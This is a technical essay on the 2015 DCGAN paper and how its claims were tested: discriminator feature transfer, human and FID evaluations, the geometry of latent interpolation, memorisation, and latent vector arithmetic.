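Most of the 2015 paper's quantitative results concern the discriminator, because the paper was mainly about learning from unlabelled images. A network that can tell real photographs from fakes may have learned features useful for other tasks. To test this, Radford and colleagues trained a DCGAN on ImageNet without labels and discarded the generator. They fed CIFAR-10 photographs to the discriminator and reduced every feature map in its convolutional layers to a 4 by 4 grid by keeping the largest value in each region, which gave 28,672 numbers per photograph. A linear classifier trained on these numbers, with CIFAR-10's labels, reached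 82.8% accuracy.

The best method based on K-means, an older technique for grouping similar image patches, reached 82.0%. Exemplar CNN, which learns to recognise heavily altered versions of the same image, reached 84.3%, beating the DCGAN. Its lead was larger with only 400 labelled images per class, at 77.4% against 73.8%. The DCGAN was not trained on CIFAR-10, so its features did at least transfer from one collection of photographs to another.

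The second test used photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, with only 1,000 labelled examples. The same procedure gave an error of 22.48%, slightly better than the previous best of 23.56%. To check whether the architecture alone explained this result, Radford and colleagues trained the same network on only the labelled examples. They tried 64 random combinations of settings, and the best gave an error of 28.87%. The gap of about six points suggests that adversarial training on unlabelled images helped. The comparison is a little loose, because 22.48% is the error on test images and 28.87% is the error on the validation images used for choosing settings.

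*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* beat the record on house numbers in June 2016, reporting an error of 8.11% with the same number of labels. Its discriminator was trained to name the digit as well as to detect fakes. According to *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning* (Donahue and Simonyan, 2019), self-supervised methods had overtaken GANs at learning features by 2019. These methods hide or alter part of an image and train a network to predict what is missing.

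Donahue and Simonyan made GANs competitive again for a time by pairing a much stronger generator with an encoder, a third network that maps images back to latent vectors. A linear classifier on the encoder's features correctly identified 61.3% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 31.0% for an earlier system of the same kind with a DCGAN-style generator. The new encoder was also much larger, which accounts for some of the gain. In a fairer comparison that changed only the generator, cutting its width to a third lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 43.6%, so better image generation seemed to go with better features.

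All the 2015 feature scores measure the discriminator, which never receives a latent vector. Its features could be excellent even if the generator's latent space had no order, so these scores can't support the paper's famous claims about smooth transitions and arithmetic in that space.

### What people could tell apart

Human judgement was the other common test of the period. Denton and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to judge LAPGAN's images, showing each one for between a twentieth of a second and two seconds. The volunteers accepted 40% of LAPGAN's images as real, far below the rate of over 90% for real CIFAR-10 photographs.

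*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* moved the test online and used paid workers as judges. The workers correctly told generated digits from real ones in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, barely better than chance. On CIFAR-10, they were right 78.7% of the time, and the researchers were right over 95% of the time. Workers also got better at spotting fakes when they received feedback on their mistakes. Scores like these depend heavily on who is judging and how hard they try.

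Neither study tested a plain DCGAN. *Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) came closer, with a similar test of a DCGAN variant on CIFAR-10. Judges made errors on 15.6% of images when the fakes came from that variant and on 24.4% when they came from a stack of two GANs. An error rate of 50% would mean that judges could not tell real images from fakes. Two years later, Shmelkov and colleagues showed pairs of generated CIFAR-100 images to five people, who judged SNGAN's image more realistic than the DCGAN's in 368 of 500 comparisons. The same people could not reliably separate SNGAN from a third GAN whose images were much less useful for training a classifier, so human comparisons could miss differences that mattered.

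### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers wanted a score that needed no volunteers. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the one that became standard, FID. The usual recipe, as *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) sets it out, starts by resizing every image to 299 by 299 pixels and passing it through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise ImageNet's categories. The program keeps 2,048 numbers from a late layer of the network. It does this for a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and then treats each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary and how they vary together. FID is the squared distance between the two clouds:

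$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one number per image instead of 2,048, the formula simplifies to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a collapsed generator produces the same image, with value 5, every time. The averages match, so the first term is zero, but the second is $(2 - 0)^2 = 4$. FID therefore rises when the generated images look wrong and when they are too much alike.

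Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging real photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and found that it rose steadily as the damage increased. The earlier Inception score does not compare generated images with real ones.

FID has well-known faults. It combines realism and variety in one number, so a bad score doesn't show which is lacking. The score also depends on how it is computed. Shmelkov and colleagues used two common methods on the same DCGAN on CIFAR-10 and got 35.6 and 42.5. FID relies on features from Inception-v3, which was trained on ImageNet's categories, so its use for faces is questionable. *HYDRO* (2026), a paper on disguising faces in photographs, points out that a perfect reconstruction gets a perfect score. A generator that returned its training photographs exactly would therefore have an excellent FID, so a low FID is no evidence against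 copying.

### From 2015 to the image models of 2026

Despite these faults, FID can show large changes. The table gives some FID scores for generated faces. The 2017 row is from the comparison by Lucic and colleagues. FFHQ is a set of face photographs from Flickr.

| Date | Model | Faces | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Tuned GANs on a DCGAN-like network | Celebrities | 30 to 66 |
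| 2025 | R3GAN | FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 2.75 |
| May 2026 | Flow-matching model | Celebrities, 256 × 256 | 4.17 |
| October 2026 | Diffusion model with face-trained encoder | FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 6.12 |
| October 2026 | Same method | FFHQ, 512 × 512 | 6.59 |

The May 2026 score comes from *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026), and the October ones from *DIME* (2026), which compared ways of encoding faces after a fairly short training run of 100,000 steps. The datasets, image sizes and training budgets differ, so the order of the recent rows means little. But scores fell from the thirties and above to single figures, which is too large a drop for those differences to explain, especially since the later images have many more pixels than the 64 by 64 bedrooms of 2015.

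The DCGAN paper is still well regarded, though its images now look dated. In April 2026 it received a Test of Time award from ICLR (2026), the machine learning conference that had published it ten years earlier. ICLR described it as one of the first successful demonstrations that a learned model could generate diverse, realistic and complex images, and credited it with starting the subfield of image generation. The bedrooms could fairly be called realistic by the standards of 2015, but the CIFAR results make the claim of diversity harder to defend.

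The leading models now work from written instructions and can edit a picture over several rounds. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presented the company's state-of-the-art model, with more natural lighting and richer textures than before. Its successor followed on 4 November, by which time people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

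Comparisons between generated images and real photographs have become close. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, describes a test by Everypixel, a company that offers its own image generator, in which 13 production professionals judged the leading models. They ranked GPT Image 2, an OpenAI model that predates both of these releases, above photographs overall, but it had no statistically clear advantage in direct comparisons. In 2016, researchers could still pick out a generated image more than 95% of the time, even at 32 by 32 pixels.

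## What does moving between two latent points show?

The first experiment that Radford and colleagues ran on latent space was to move through it and look at how the picture changed. The usual method, interpolation, takes two latent vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ and generates images from points on the straight line between them:

$$z(t) = (1-t)\,z_1 + t\,z_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t = 0$ the generator produces the first image and at $t = 1$ the second. At $t = 0.5$ its input is the average of the two vectors. This differs from averaging the two pictures, which would give a double exposure.

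Goodfellow and colleagues had printed two such paths in 2014, from a GAN trained on handwritten digits. In one, a 1 turns into a 5, and in the other, a 7 turns into a 1. They drew no conclusion about memorisation from these paths. To check for memorisation, they printed the closest training image next to some of their samples.

The DCGAN paper shows bedrooms generated along a path through nine random latent points. In one row, a room without a window gradually gains a giant one. In another, what looks like a television gradually becomes a window. Radford and colleagues judged that every image could plausibly be a bedroom.

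The DCGAN paper treats sharp transitions along a walk between two latent points as a sign of memorisation. If the walk instead changes the content of the scene, for example by adding or removing objects, the paper infers that "the model has learned relevant and interesting representations". It does not claim that a smooth path rules out memorisation, but others soon did. *BEGAN* (2017), which introduced a GAN for faces, used smooth paths between real photographs from outside the training data to verify that the model had generalised rather than simply memorised. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) similarly takes a path with no sudden jumps as a sign that its latent space is meaningful.

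### The middle of the line is too short

Straight paths between latent points are flawed because points near the middle lie much closer to the origin than the vectors the generator received in training, as White (2016) pointed out in *Sampling Generative Networks*.

Radford and colleagues do not give the range of their uniform prior, but Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks*, name −1 to 1 as the usual choice. The square of a number drawn from that range averages 1/3, so a vector of 100 such numbers has a squared length of about 33.3 on average and a typical length of about 5.77. The length varies little between draws. The square of one coordinate has a variance of $1/5 - 1/9 = 4/45$, so the squared length has a standard deviation of 2.98, which corresponds to about 0.26 in the length.

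Averaging two independent draws halves the variance of each coordinate, from 1/3 to 1/6. The midpoint has a squared length of about 16.7 and a length of about 4.08. That is 1.69 short of the typical length, or about 6.5 standard deviations. More generally, the expected squared length along the path is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z(t)\|^2 = \frac{100}{3}\left[t^2 + (1-t)^2\right]$$

so a quarter of the way along, the vector is already 4.7 standard deviations short. A different symmetric range, such as −2 to 2, would stretch every length equally and leave these counts unchanged. Five passes through the bedroom photographs use roughly 30 million latent vectors, and almost certainly none of them was as short as a typical midpoint.

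In 100 dimensions nearly all the volume of the training range lies far from the centre, so random draws almost never land near it, even though a uniform prior gives every point in the range, including the midpoint between two draws, the same density. *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) discusses this apparent paradox. In the paper's simulation of a million pairs of vectors, the lengths of the midpoints barely overlapped with the lengths of ordinary draws.

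### Following an arc

White's remedy, which came from computer animation, was to travel along an arc. To derive it, take two vectors of equal length with an angle $\theta$ between them. The direction at right angles to $z_1$, in the plane that contains both, is $e = (z_2 - z_1\cos\theta)/\sin\theta$. Turning from $z_1$ towards $z_2$ by a fraction $t$ of the angle gives $z_1\cos(t\theta) + e\sin(t\theta)$. Substituting for $e$ and simplifying gives the formula for spherical interpolation:

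$$z(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2$$

Two random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, usually within about 6 degrees. At 90 degrees, spherical interpolation gives each endpoint a weight of 0.71 at the midpoint, compared with 0.5 for straight-line interpolation. The spherical midpoint therefore points in the same direction as the straight-line one but is 1.41 times as long, which restores the endpoints' length of 5.77.

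White compared straight paths and arcs between the same endpoints on a DCGAN with a uniform prior. Only the straight paths gave weak images near the centre, though White judged this by eye and gave no score. The comparison suggests that a bad image halfway along a straight line may come from an input unlike those the generator was trained on, and so be weak evidence of what it has learned. The bedrooms in the DCGAN paper came from straight lines, according to Agustsson and colleagues, so they looked plausible despite this disadvantage.

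The arc corrects the length but not everything else. If a coordinate is 0.9 in both vectors, the spherical midpoint has about 1.27 there, which is outside the range of the prior. On average this happens to about 9 of the 100 coordinates. Agustsson and colleagues proposed a correction that restores the whole distribution. It finds where a coordinate of the straight path ranks among all the values it could have had, and replaces it with the value of the same rank in the prior. For a midpoint coordinate $y$ and a uniform prior, this works out as

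$$\tilde{y} = y\,(2 - |y|)$$

which moves 0.5 to 0.75 and never leaves the range. They tried it on DCGANs trained on bedrooms and on small icons, and reported better images than the uncorrected operations gave.

Changing the prior does not easily solve the problem. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) shows that linear interpolation cannot preserve any of the usual priors, because they have a finite mean. If the average of two draws had the same distribution as one draw, so would the average of four, eight, and so on. But the average converges to the mean as the number of draws grows, so the prior would have to be a single point.

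For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the correction of Agustsson and colleagues simply divides the point on the straight line by $\sqrt{t^2 + (1-t)^2}$. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, use the same rescaling for Gaussian priors and extend it to others, including uniform ones. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image diffusion model whose input is 36,864 Gaussian numbers. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs from the same class, ran the model backwards to find a latent vector for each, and generated images from points between the two vectors. A separate classifier then predicted the class of each generated image.

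| Path between two photographs | Images assigned to the right class | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 |
| Arc | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Rescaled line | 67.4% | 38.9 |

The straight line performs badly partly because its midpoints are shorter than typical latent vectors, and the gap grows with the number of dimensions. For this model, typical vectors have a length of 192 and midpoints about 136, a difference of some 80 standard deviations. The rescaled line does slightly better than the arc, but this is harder to interpret because the two paths almost coincide for independent random vectors in this many dimensions.

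Bodin and colleagues also showed that a vector of the most likely length can fail to produce a proper image if its entries are all equal. The network had come to rely on properties of random vectors besides length, such as having entries that differ.

Spherical paths have since been used to train models as well as inspect them. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) trains an image model along arcs, with a separate arc for each position in the compressed image. The method needs a special rule for vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, where $\sin\theta$ approaches zero and many arcs are equally short.

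If every point on a corrected path follows the prior, then every image on it is an ordinary random sample, and its realism shows no more than a page of random samples would. The order of the images adds evidence about which properties change gradually and which stay fixed.

### How much smoothness is guaranteed

Some smoothness would appear whatever the generator had learned. Every layer of a DCGAN generator is a continuous function once training has fixed the weights. A small enough step in latent space therefore always produces a small change in the image. There is a number $L$, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how fast the image can change:

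$$\|G(z') - G(z)\| \le L\,\|z' - z\|$$

Even a generator that has memorised its training set changes continuously from one photograph to another, though very quickly. Along a path, it would produce one training photograph for a while, pass through a short stretch of odd intermediate images, and then settle on another. A figure that shows only a few images from each path could miss that stretch and make the change look like a jump.

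*Few-shot Image Generation with Mixup-based Distance Learning* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined latent paths in GANs known to overfit. Recent designs trained on only ten images typically collapsed or memorised the images almost perfectly. Along paths through the memorising generators, the output barely changed for stretches and then changed abruptly. Kong and colleagues then added a loss term that encourages the generator's output for a mixture of latent vectors to resemble the output for each vector in proportion to its share. This smoothed the paths and reduced copying. On a set of cartoon faces, FastGAN's FID improved from 123.7 to 107.6.

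This supports the first half of Radford and colleagues' inference, since copying did produce sharp transitions. It is weaker support for the reverse claim that a smooth path means no copying, because ten images leave wide gaps between memorised pictures. A generator that had memorised millions of bedrooms could, in principle, place similar rooms side by side in latent space, making each transition too small to notice.

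Realistic intermediate images are better evidence than smoothness. A cross-fade between two photographs is smooth, but its middle frames show two transparent rooms on top of each other. If the middle frames are instead coherent rooms, the generator has done more than blend pixels. The growing window is a good example, because a generator that only replayed photographs would need a series of pictures of nearly the same room with larger and larger windows. A collection of separate bedroom photographs probably contains few such series.

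The test in *BEGAN* is stricter in one respect, because its paths run between real photographs that were not in the training data. An optimiser searched for the latent vector whose image came closest to each photograph, a technique others later used to measure overfitting. The generator still only approximated each photograph, and the conclusion was based on how continuous the paths looked.

### The same paths without a discriminator

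Bojanowski and colleagues wanted to know how much of a GAN's behaviour comes from the adversarial game and how much from the convolutional generator. Their method, Generative Latent Optimization (GLO), keeps the DCGAN generator and has no discriminator. It gives every training photograph $x_i$ a latent vector $z_i$ of its own and solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{z_i}\,\ell\big(G_\theta(z_i),\,x_i\big)$$

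where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. Training works like this.

1. The program gives each photograph a starting vector, computed with a standard method for compressing data.
2. It generates an image from the vector and compares it with the photograph.
3. It uses the gradient to adjust both the generator and the vector.
4. If the vector has become longer than 1, the program shrinks it back to length 1.

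Bojanowski and colleagues generated new images by fitting a Gaussian to all the learned vectors and sampling from it. They trained the model on datasets including about 200,000 celebrity portraits and 3 million bedroom images.

In a convolutional generator trained without an adversary, straight paths between learned vectors produced different images from a plain cross-fade of the same pictures. Faces turned slowly from one pose to the other, and bedrooms also changed in ways that a cross-fade could not produce. The difference was clearest in the middle of the path. Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for such paths, since a convolutional generator that has to compress many photographs can produce them. Similar paths in a DCGAN are little evidence of anything special about adversarial training.

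GLO also complicates the link between smooth paths and memorisation, because it is trained to reproduce the training photographs. With 100 numbers per bedroom, a typical pixel was still off by about 7% of the full brightness range. The network could not store every room exactly, which suggests that it had to store what rooms have in common.

GLO's paths are stronger evidence than a GAN's in another respect, because GLO's objective scores only the images at the learned vectors, not those in between. *Generative Adversarial Interpolative Autoencoding* (Sainburg, Thielk and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Ordinary autoencoder training does nothing to make the points between two images decode to something realistic, so when they give plausible faces, the network has generalised beyond its training objective. A GAN's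 discriminator, by contrast, scores images from the whole prior, so training has already pushed the images on a corrected path towards realism.

Sainburg and colleagues trained a model directly to produce realistic paths between latent points. It mixes the latent vectors of two images, decodes the mixture and uses a discriminator to judge the result. The model produced smooth, realistic changes between celebrity faces. A good path here mainly shows that the training worked, and is weaker evidence of what the network would have learned without the extra training objective.

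### When the data come in separate pieces

On some data, the staircase is the best a generator can do. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) starts with a case in which every real data point is either −2 or +2. The generator receives one number, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If it is continuous and produces both values, it must also produce every value between them. At best, its output can change steeply from one value to the other, so that few inputs produce values in between.

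Khayatkhoei and colleagues treat the ten classes of handwritten digits as separate pieces of the data, with minor exceptions such as certain 4s and 9s that look alike. A path from a 7 to a 1 can stay realistic, because the bar of the 7 can shrink until only a 1 is left, and people write many of the shapes in between. But a path from a 1 to a 5 is likely to pass through shapes that aren't digits. If the generator crosses that stretch quickly, the path has a sharp transition. Radford and colleagues would have read this as a sign of memorisation, but here it is a sign that the generator avoids producing shapes that aren't digits.

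Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, worked out how much nonsense is unavoidable. Suppose the real images form two equally common groups at least a distance $D$ apart, and the prior is Gaussian. To get from one group to the other, the image has to change by at least $D$. Since the image changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, the latent vector must travel at least $D/L$. A border zone at least that wide therefore separates the latent vectors of the two groups, and it produces images that belong to neither. The shape that wastes the fewest draws is a flat slab through the centre of the prior. When the zone is thin, the wasted share is at least about

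$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{D}{L}$$

If $D/L$ is 0.1, at least 4% of the generator's images belong to neither group. A steeper generator, with a larger $L$, produces fewer such images. More groups create more borders, and Tanielian and colleagues proved that for a fixed steepness the share of good images falls towards zero as the number of groups grows.

They also found these zones in trained networks, by measuring how quickly the image changes around each latent vector. The images from the steepest places included shapes that resembled both a 0 and a 6 for handwritten digits, and shoes with unrealistic shapes for small pictures of clothing. For digits, precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, was 91.2%. Discarding the steepest 20% of samples raised it to 93.3% but lowered recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, from 93.7% to 91.8%.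 The gain in precision is small, so most of the generator's poor digits must have come from less steep places or had other causes.

Khayatkhoei and colleagues showed the effect in photographs by training one generator on a mix of 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms. It produced faces, bedrooms, and images that combined the two. They then trained five smaller generators together, encouraged each to specialise, and learned how often to use each one as part of the training. This system learned faces and bedrooms separately, and FID improved from 8.30 to 7.67.

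Khayatkhoei and colleagues also point out that a single continuous generator can't output its training images and nothing else, because those images are isolated points. This rules out only exact copying of the whole set. The border zones can still be thin enough that almost every sample is a copy, as in the generators that Kong and colleagues trained on ten images. Khayatkhoei and colleagues say that their argument does not cover overfitting in general.

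They assumed that natural images fall into separate pieces, and left testing that assumption to future work. For bedrooms, the answer may depend on the path. Real windows vary in size, so a window can grow through a series of rooms that could all exist. A television that turns into a window has to become an object that is neither, though at 64 by 64 pixels a bright rectangle on a wall could be taken for either one.

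## What does adding and subtracting latent vectors show?

A path between two latent vectors only blends them. Radford and colleagues also tried subtracting one vector from another, an idea they took from work on language. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen", excluding the three input words. Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether latent vectors for faces would behave the same way.

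Their recipe has five steps.

1. Pick three generated faces for each concept, for example three smiling women, three women with neutral expressions and three men with neutral expressions.
2. Average the three latent vectors within each group.
3. Take the smiling-woman average, subtract the neutral-woman average and add the neutral-man average.
4. Run the generator on the resulting vector, $y$.
5. Add a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to every coordinate of $y$, and generate an image from that. Do this eight times.

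Taking the latent vector for a smiling woman, subtracting the one for a neutral woman and adding the one for a neutral man produced a smiling man and eight close variants. Similarly, subtracting the vector for men without glasses from the vector for men with glasses, then adding the vector for women without glasses, produced women with glasses. Doing the same arithmetic on pixels produced what the DCGAN paper calls "noisy overlap due to misalignment". Two faces rarely have their mouths in exactly the same place, so subtracting one picture from another leaves faint traces of both.

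The eight variants add limited evidence because they all lie close to $y$. If the prior runs from −1 to 1, as is usual, the added noise moves $y$ by about 1.44, while two random latent vectors are about 8.16 apart. The variants show that the smiling man is not an isolated accident, but they are all the same man with small changes, so they count as one success.

Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from averaged samples of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding different amounts of this vector to random samples turned the heads, and they concluded that "face pose is also modeled linearly in Z space". This is better evidence than the smiling man example, because it applies one vector to faces that weren't used to make it.

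### Why one example per concept was not enough

Sums of single vectors were unstable, and averaging three examples fixed this. Radford and colleagues do not explain why, but a short calculation fits their report. Assume that the prior is uniform from −1 to 1 and that all the vectors are independent draws. Each coordinate then has a variance of 1/3. Averaging $n$ draws divides the variance by $n$, and adding or subtracting three such averages multiplies it by three. Over 100 coordinates,

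$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y\|^2 = 100 \times 3 \times \frac{1}{3n} = \frac{100}{n}$$

so the typical length of $y$ is $10/\sqrt{n}$. Some coordinates also fall outside the range of the prior, where the generator never received an input in training.

| Examples averaged per concept | Typical length of $y$ | Coordinates of $y$ outside the prior's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 33 of 100 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 16 of 100 |
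| 3 | 5.77 | 8 of 100 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4 of 100 |
| Ordinary random vector | 5.77 | 0 |

Combining three single vectors, one per concept, gives a vector about 16 standard deviations longer than the average vector the generator was trained on. If each concept's vector is instead the average of three examples, the expected length of the result matches the training average.

The vectors were not independent, because the faces in each group were chosen for looking alike. Averaging keeps whatever the vectors for smiling women have in common. The length of the resulting vector is still near 5.77 if these shared parts add up as the arithmetic assumes and are about equally long for every concept.

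Agustsson and colleagues list this kind of analogy among the operations that push inputs away from the prior. For a Gaussian prior, their correction divides a sum of three single vectors by $\sqrt{3}$. They also tested a DCGAN on overlong inputs by starting from a random vector and taking repeated random steps without any correction. Each step changed each coordinate by up to 0.5. The vector tends to lengthen along the way, and after eight steps its typical length is 10, the same as for a sum of three single vectors. The generated bedrooms became unrecognisable as the walks went on.

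Apart from its effect on length, averaging also reduces accidental differences between faces. A smiling woman and a neutral woman also differ in hair, age, lighting and pose, and the difference between their two vectors includes all of that. Averaging three vectors of each kind shrinks these accidental differences by a factor of about 1.7. Dividing a sum of single vectors by $\sqrt{3}$ would correct the length but leave the accidental differences in place, so it would separate the two effects. Radford and colleagues did not report this test.

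*Adapters as Data* (November 2026) ran into the same problem in a latent space where each point represents a small set of add-on weights encoding one person's face. Subtracting one identity from another gave sensible faces, but the plain sum of two gave an overloaded one, which the paper attributes to leaving the latent space's natural range. Length alone may not explain this. For independent vectors centred on zero, a difference is on average as long as a sum, so the two codes probably share a common part that subtraction removes.

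### What would count as failure

Radford and colleagues showed a few examples of latent vector arithmetic and one set of faces turning. They chose the examples by eye and gave no success rate. The examples covered only smiles, glasses and pose, all on generated faces. They also did not define what would count as a failure, which matters because a face generator nearly always produces some kind of face.

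A generator could also produce a smiling man by chance. White tabulated the labels in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Smiling men make up 17% of the portraits, and about 40% of the men smile. If a sum only kept the face male, a generator trained on CelebA would still produce a smiling man about 40% of the time. Radford and colleagues used a different set of faces, so their rate could differ, but a handful of good pictures can't rule out that the smiles were due to chance.

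A proper test would fix the rules in advance. A program would pick the example faces at random from labelled samples, run the sum a thousand times and use a classifier to count how many results are both male and smiling. A result would also fail if anything else changed, such as age or hair colour. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in text-to-image models, uses roughly this approach. It adds an attribute vector at increasing strengths and checks whether a classifier's confidence in the attribute rises steadily. A separate score shows when the picture stops depicting the original concept. The paper also compares the sum of the vectors for "black" and "female" with a vector estimated directly for the combination.

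*LinSlot* (2026), which studies networks that give each object in a scene its own vector, uses a control that would work well for faces. It estimates the same change twice from different images and measures how closely the two directions agree, using pairs of unrelated changes as the baseline. For a DCGAN, the same control would compare a smile vector estimated from women with one estimated from men. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Unrelated directions in 100 dimensions have a similarity of 0, give or take about 0.1, so even a similarity of 0.4 would be strong evidence of a shared smile direction.

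Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, measured how well the analogies hold. They generated faces with a GAN trained on CelebA and sorted them with a classifier. For each pair of attributes, such as smiling and glasses, they computed the mean latent vector of four groups (both, either one, neither). If attributes combine by addition, "both" minus "glasses only" plus "neither" should equal "smiling only". Their Latent Algebra Score is the squared size of the mismatch divided by the mean squared length of a latent vector, so a lower score means a closer match. The score was 0.0075 with a Gaussian prior and 0.0056 with a prior that puts more vectors near the origin.

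Scores that small can occur without any structure, because the mean of many random vectors is close to zero. With randomly assigned labels and $n$ vectors in each group, the expected score would be $4/n$, or about 0.0075 for groups of about 530. The score needs to be compared with a shuffled-label baseline before it can count as evidence that the analogies hold.

Bojanowski and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on GLO, their generator with a DCGAN-like architecture trained without a discriminator. They took the average vector for three men in sunglasses, subtracted the average for three men without sunglasses, and added the average for three women without sunglasses. The result was an image of a woman in sunglasses. This was one example, judged by eye, but it improves on the 2015 experiment because each vector corresponds to a real photograph.

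Arithmetic on latent vectors has been counted among the signs that GANs generalise. But it also works with GLO, whose generator is trained to reproduce its training photographs. Like GLO's smooth paths between images, it is therefore poor evidence against copying.

### Attribute vectors from labelled faces

White replaced the hand-picked trios with thousands of labelled photographs. A smile vector is the mean latent vector of the smiling faces minus the mean of the others, and adding it to any face's latent vector should make that face smile. Averaging over so many faces removes most accidental differences between individuals. This method requires an encoder to turn photographs into latent vectors, which a plain DCGAN lacks, so White used a variational autoencoder and a GAN that has an encoder.

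White built an online service that added and removed smiles. He found that removing a smile also made a face look more male, which the label counts explain.

| Share of CelebA | Male | Not male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

Men are 35% of the smiling faces (17 out of 48) and 48% of the others (25 out of 52). Suppose that smiling and being male each add a fixed vector to a face. The difference between the two means is then

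$$v_{\text{smile}} + (0.35 - 0.48)\,v_{\text{male}} = v_{\text{smile}} - 0.13\,v_{\text{male}}$$

and subtracting it to remove a smile adds 13% of a male vector. Open mouths are a far worse case. They occur in 75% of smiling faces and 23% of the rest, so the smile vector contains about half of an open-mouth vector.

White corrected this by repeating some of the photographs until every combination of the two attributes appeared equally often. The share of men was then the same on both sides, so the unwanted term disappeared, and with it the change of sex. The same method gave separate controls for smiling and for opening the mouth. It works only for attributes that somebody has labelled. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) describes the same problem in GAN directions found by training a classifier on random latent vectors, because these directions take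 on the bias of the generator's training data.

Subtracting a blur vector made from CelebA's labels sharpened faces but also brightened them, probably because the people who labelled the photographs tended to call dark ones blurry. CelebA has no brightness label that could be used to balance the data, so White instead blurred a large set of photographs with a filter, encoded both versions and took the difference between the two mean latent vectors. Applying the resulting vector sharpened faces without brightening them.

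The 2015 vector arithmetic manually controlled for gender by using women on both sides of the subtraction, but it did not control for other attributes. Open mouths were probably more common among the three smiling women than among the three neutral women, so part of the smiling man's expression may come from a vector for open mouths.

White also turned attribute vectors into classifiers. To detect smiles, the program multiplies a face's latent vector by the smile vector, coordinate by coordinate, and labels the face "smiling" if the sum of the products is high. Over all 40 attributes, this method averaged 86% accuracy for the autoencoder and 84% for the GAN, close to the 87% of the best purpose-built classifier in the comparison. These averages overstate how well the method works, because few celebrities are bald or wear hats, and a classifier that always answers "no" does well on such labels.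 Smiling is nearly balanced, so always answering "no" scores 52%. On that label, the autoencoder scored 87% and the GAN only 68%. The smile direction in White's GAN captured only part of what distinguishes smiling faces, though encoder errors may explain some of the gap.

### The word analogies behind the test

The word results that prompted the experiment have not held up as simply as "king minus man plus woman" suggests. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all vectors have length 1, Mikolov's method picks the word $w$ with the highest value of

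$$\cos(w, \text{king}) - \cos(w, \text{man}) + \cos(w, \text{woman})$$

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" amounts to searching for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" and unlike "man". One study compared vectors from a neural network with long vectors based on counts of each word's neighbours. On 19,544 analogy questions, the count vectors gave 45.1% correct answers and the neural vectors 62.7%. When the similarities were multiplied and divided instead of added and subtracted, the scores were 68.2% for the count vectors and 66.7% for the neural vectors. The network had preserved a pattern already in the text rather than discovering a new one.

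Word analogy tests usually bar the three question words from being the answer. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) found that without this rule, the word nearest to the sum was the third question word ("king" in "man is to woman as king is to what?") 93% of the time. Simpler methods also did surprisingly well on some questions. For plurals, ignoring the first two words and returning the nearest neighbour of the third was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Reversing a question should make no difference if the offset is consistent, but for American cities and their states, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%.

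Some of these problems don't apply to images. The generator produces an image directly from the summed vector, so there is no nearest-neighbour search and no answers are excluded. Levy and Goldberg's objection is also weaker for images. Word counts matched the neural network on analogies once similarities were multiplied instead of added, but adding and subtracting pixels produced ghostly overlapping faces. Aligning the faces first would make the pixel comparison fairer.

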